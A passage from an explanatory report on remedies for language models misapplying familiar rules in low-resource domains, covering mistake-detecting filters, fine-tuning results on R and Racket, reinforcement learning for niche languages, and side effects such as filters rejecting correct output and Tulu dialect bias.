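In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) built filters from the mistakes a model makes. They collected sample outputs, used a compiler or another checker to find the invalid ones, and had a larger model write the filters, which are short programs that recognize recurring mistakes. When a filter detects a mistake in unfinished output, the system abandons the attempt, blocks that continuation and starts again.

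The filters work well for weak models. They raised the share of Qwen2.5 1.5B's TypeScript programs that compiled from 16% to 70%. The number of problems the model solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 16 to 29 out of 50, so it wasn't just writing trivial programs that compiled. But it used about ten times as many tokens because it had to restart so often. The filters barely helped Gemma 3 12B, whose programs already compiled 95% of the time.

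This makes the filters usable for someone who runs a small model and has a compiler for the target language. They are much less promising for a strong model or for silent errors. A filter that blocked `x[-1]` in R would stop the model from misusing it, but would also block correct programs that use it to leave out the first value. In law, a filter could block citations to another country's statutes, but it could not stop a model from interpreting a German statute as if Californian rules applied.

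### Further training

Further training can teach a model rules it never learned, and enough examples can also make the model more likely to apply the target domain's rules instead of the familiar domain's. It is the most expensive remedy, and it can make a model worse.

In the "No Silver Bullet" study, Giagnorio and colleagues fine-tuned five models on about 38,000 R functions or 40,000 Racket functions. For four of these models, the table compares the results of fine-tuning with those of including two solved examples in the prompt.

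| Model | R: no help | R: examples | R: fine-tuned | Racket: no help | Racket: examples | Racket: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1B | 13.9% | 14.1% | 16.7% | 7.0% | 8.4% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 29.6% | 30.9% | 26.4% | 20.4% | 24.6% | 31.7% |
| Code Llama 13B | 15.2% | 19.7% | 16.6% | 14.8% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 30.2% | 38.3% | 25.3% | 32.5% | 36.2% | 28.0% |

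The smallest model gained the most from training relative to its original score, but gained little from examples, perhaps because it couldn't use a complicated prompt. The largest model gained from examples but got worse with training. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that there was too little data to update so many parameters properly, so training damaged what the model had already learned.

A model's starting score fits the results better than its size does. Across all five models and both languages, training helped whenever a model started below 21% and hurt whenever it started above 29%. Size can't be the whole explanation, because training made the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model worse at R but made the larger Code Llama model better.

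The quality of the training data may be the reason. A 15-billion-parameter model had translated the functions from Python, and the data included only translations that passed tests. Training on code of that quality could help a weak model a lot but make a stronger one write worse code. This would also fit the later work in which Giagnorio and colleagues used further pre-training to improve a 32-billion-parameter model's Gleam and MoonBit, since the model had started with almost no knowledge of either language.

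Training can also reward a model for code that works. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward, and judged programs only by what they did when run. The training made models of up to 8 billion parameters better at writing Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran, and reduced basic language mistakes. Because the reward depends on results, the method could also correct silent errors, but only if the training problems include cases where the two languages behave differently.

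Documentation can supply training data when real examples are scarce. In *Synthetic Function Demonstrations Improve Generation in Low-Resource Programming Languages*, a strong model used documentation to write demonstrations of Excel functions. Fine-tuning smaller models on these demonstrations had advantages over ordinary retrieval.

The training examples need to cover as many of the differing rules as possible. In the Python 4 experiment by Baines and colleagues, training on examples of four unusual rules made the larger models less likely to use another unusual rule that was not in the examples.

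### Side effects

The simplest instruction, "Don't use anything from Python", can cause more errors than it prevents. In the earlier invented test of a small language, the model correctly answered 90% of the 900 questions on shared rules and 20% of the 100 on divergent rules. Suppose the instruction raises the second figure to 80%, a gain of 60 correct answers. If it also makes the model less likely to apply the shared rules, and accuracy on them falls by more than 6.7 percentage points, the loss outweighs the gain. An instruction that lists only the divergent rules avoids most of this loss.

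A ban on every Kannada word would make Tulu less natural, because Tulu speakers borrow words for things such as computers and the internet from English or Kannada. The native speakers judged 68% of the models' uses of such words appropriate, but using *naanu* for "I" was always a mistake. Even with the full prompt, responses often sounded translated, and fluency ratings averaged 3.6 out of 5.

A remedy may favor one version of the target domain. The Tulu grammar notes relied mainly on the dialect of Mangalore, the region's largest city. Roman letters helped the models, but Tulu speakers may prefer a script with a longer history in their community.

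Filters can also reject correct answers, especially from a model other than the one they were built for. Kim and colleagues' system learned to reject TypeScript that began with a blank space or line, because Qwen2.5 1.5B almost always followed it with an empty program. Gemma often started valid programs with a blank line, so the same filter would have blocked most of its output.

Lists of rules also need upkeep. The experiment with wrong grammar notes suggests that a model will follow a mistaken list even when it would do better without one. If a language changes and nobody updates the list, the model may keep writing code for the old version.
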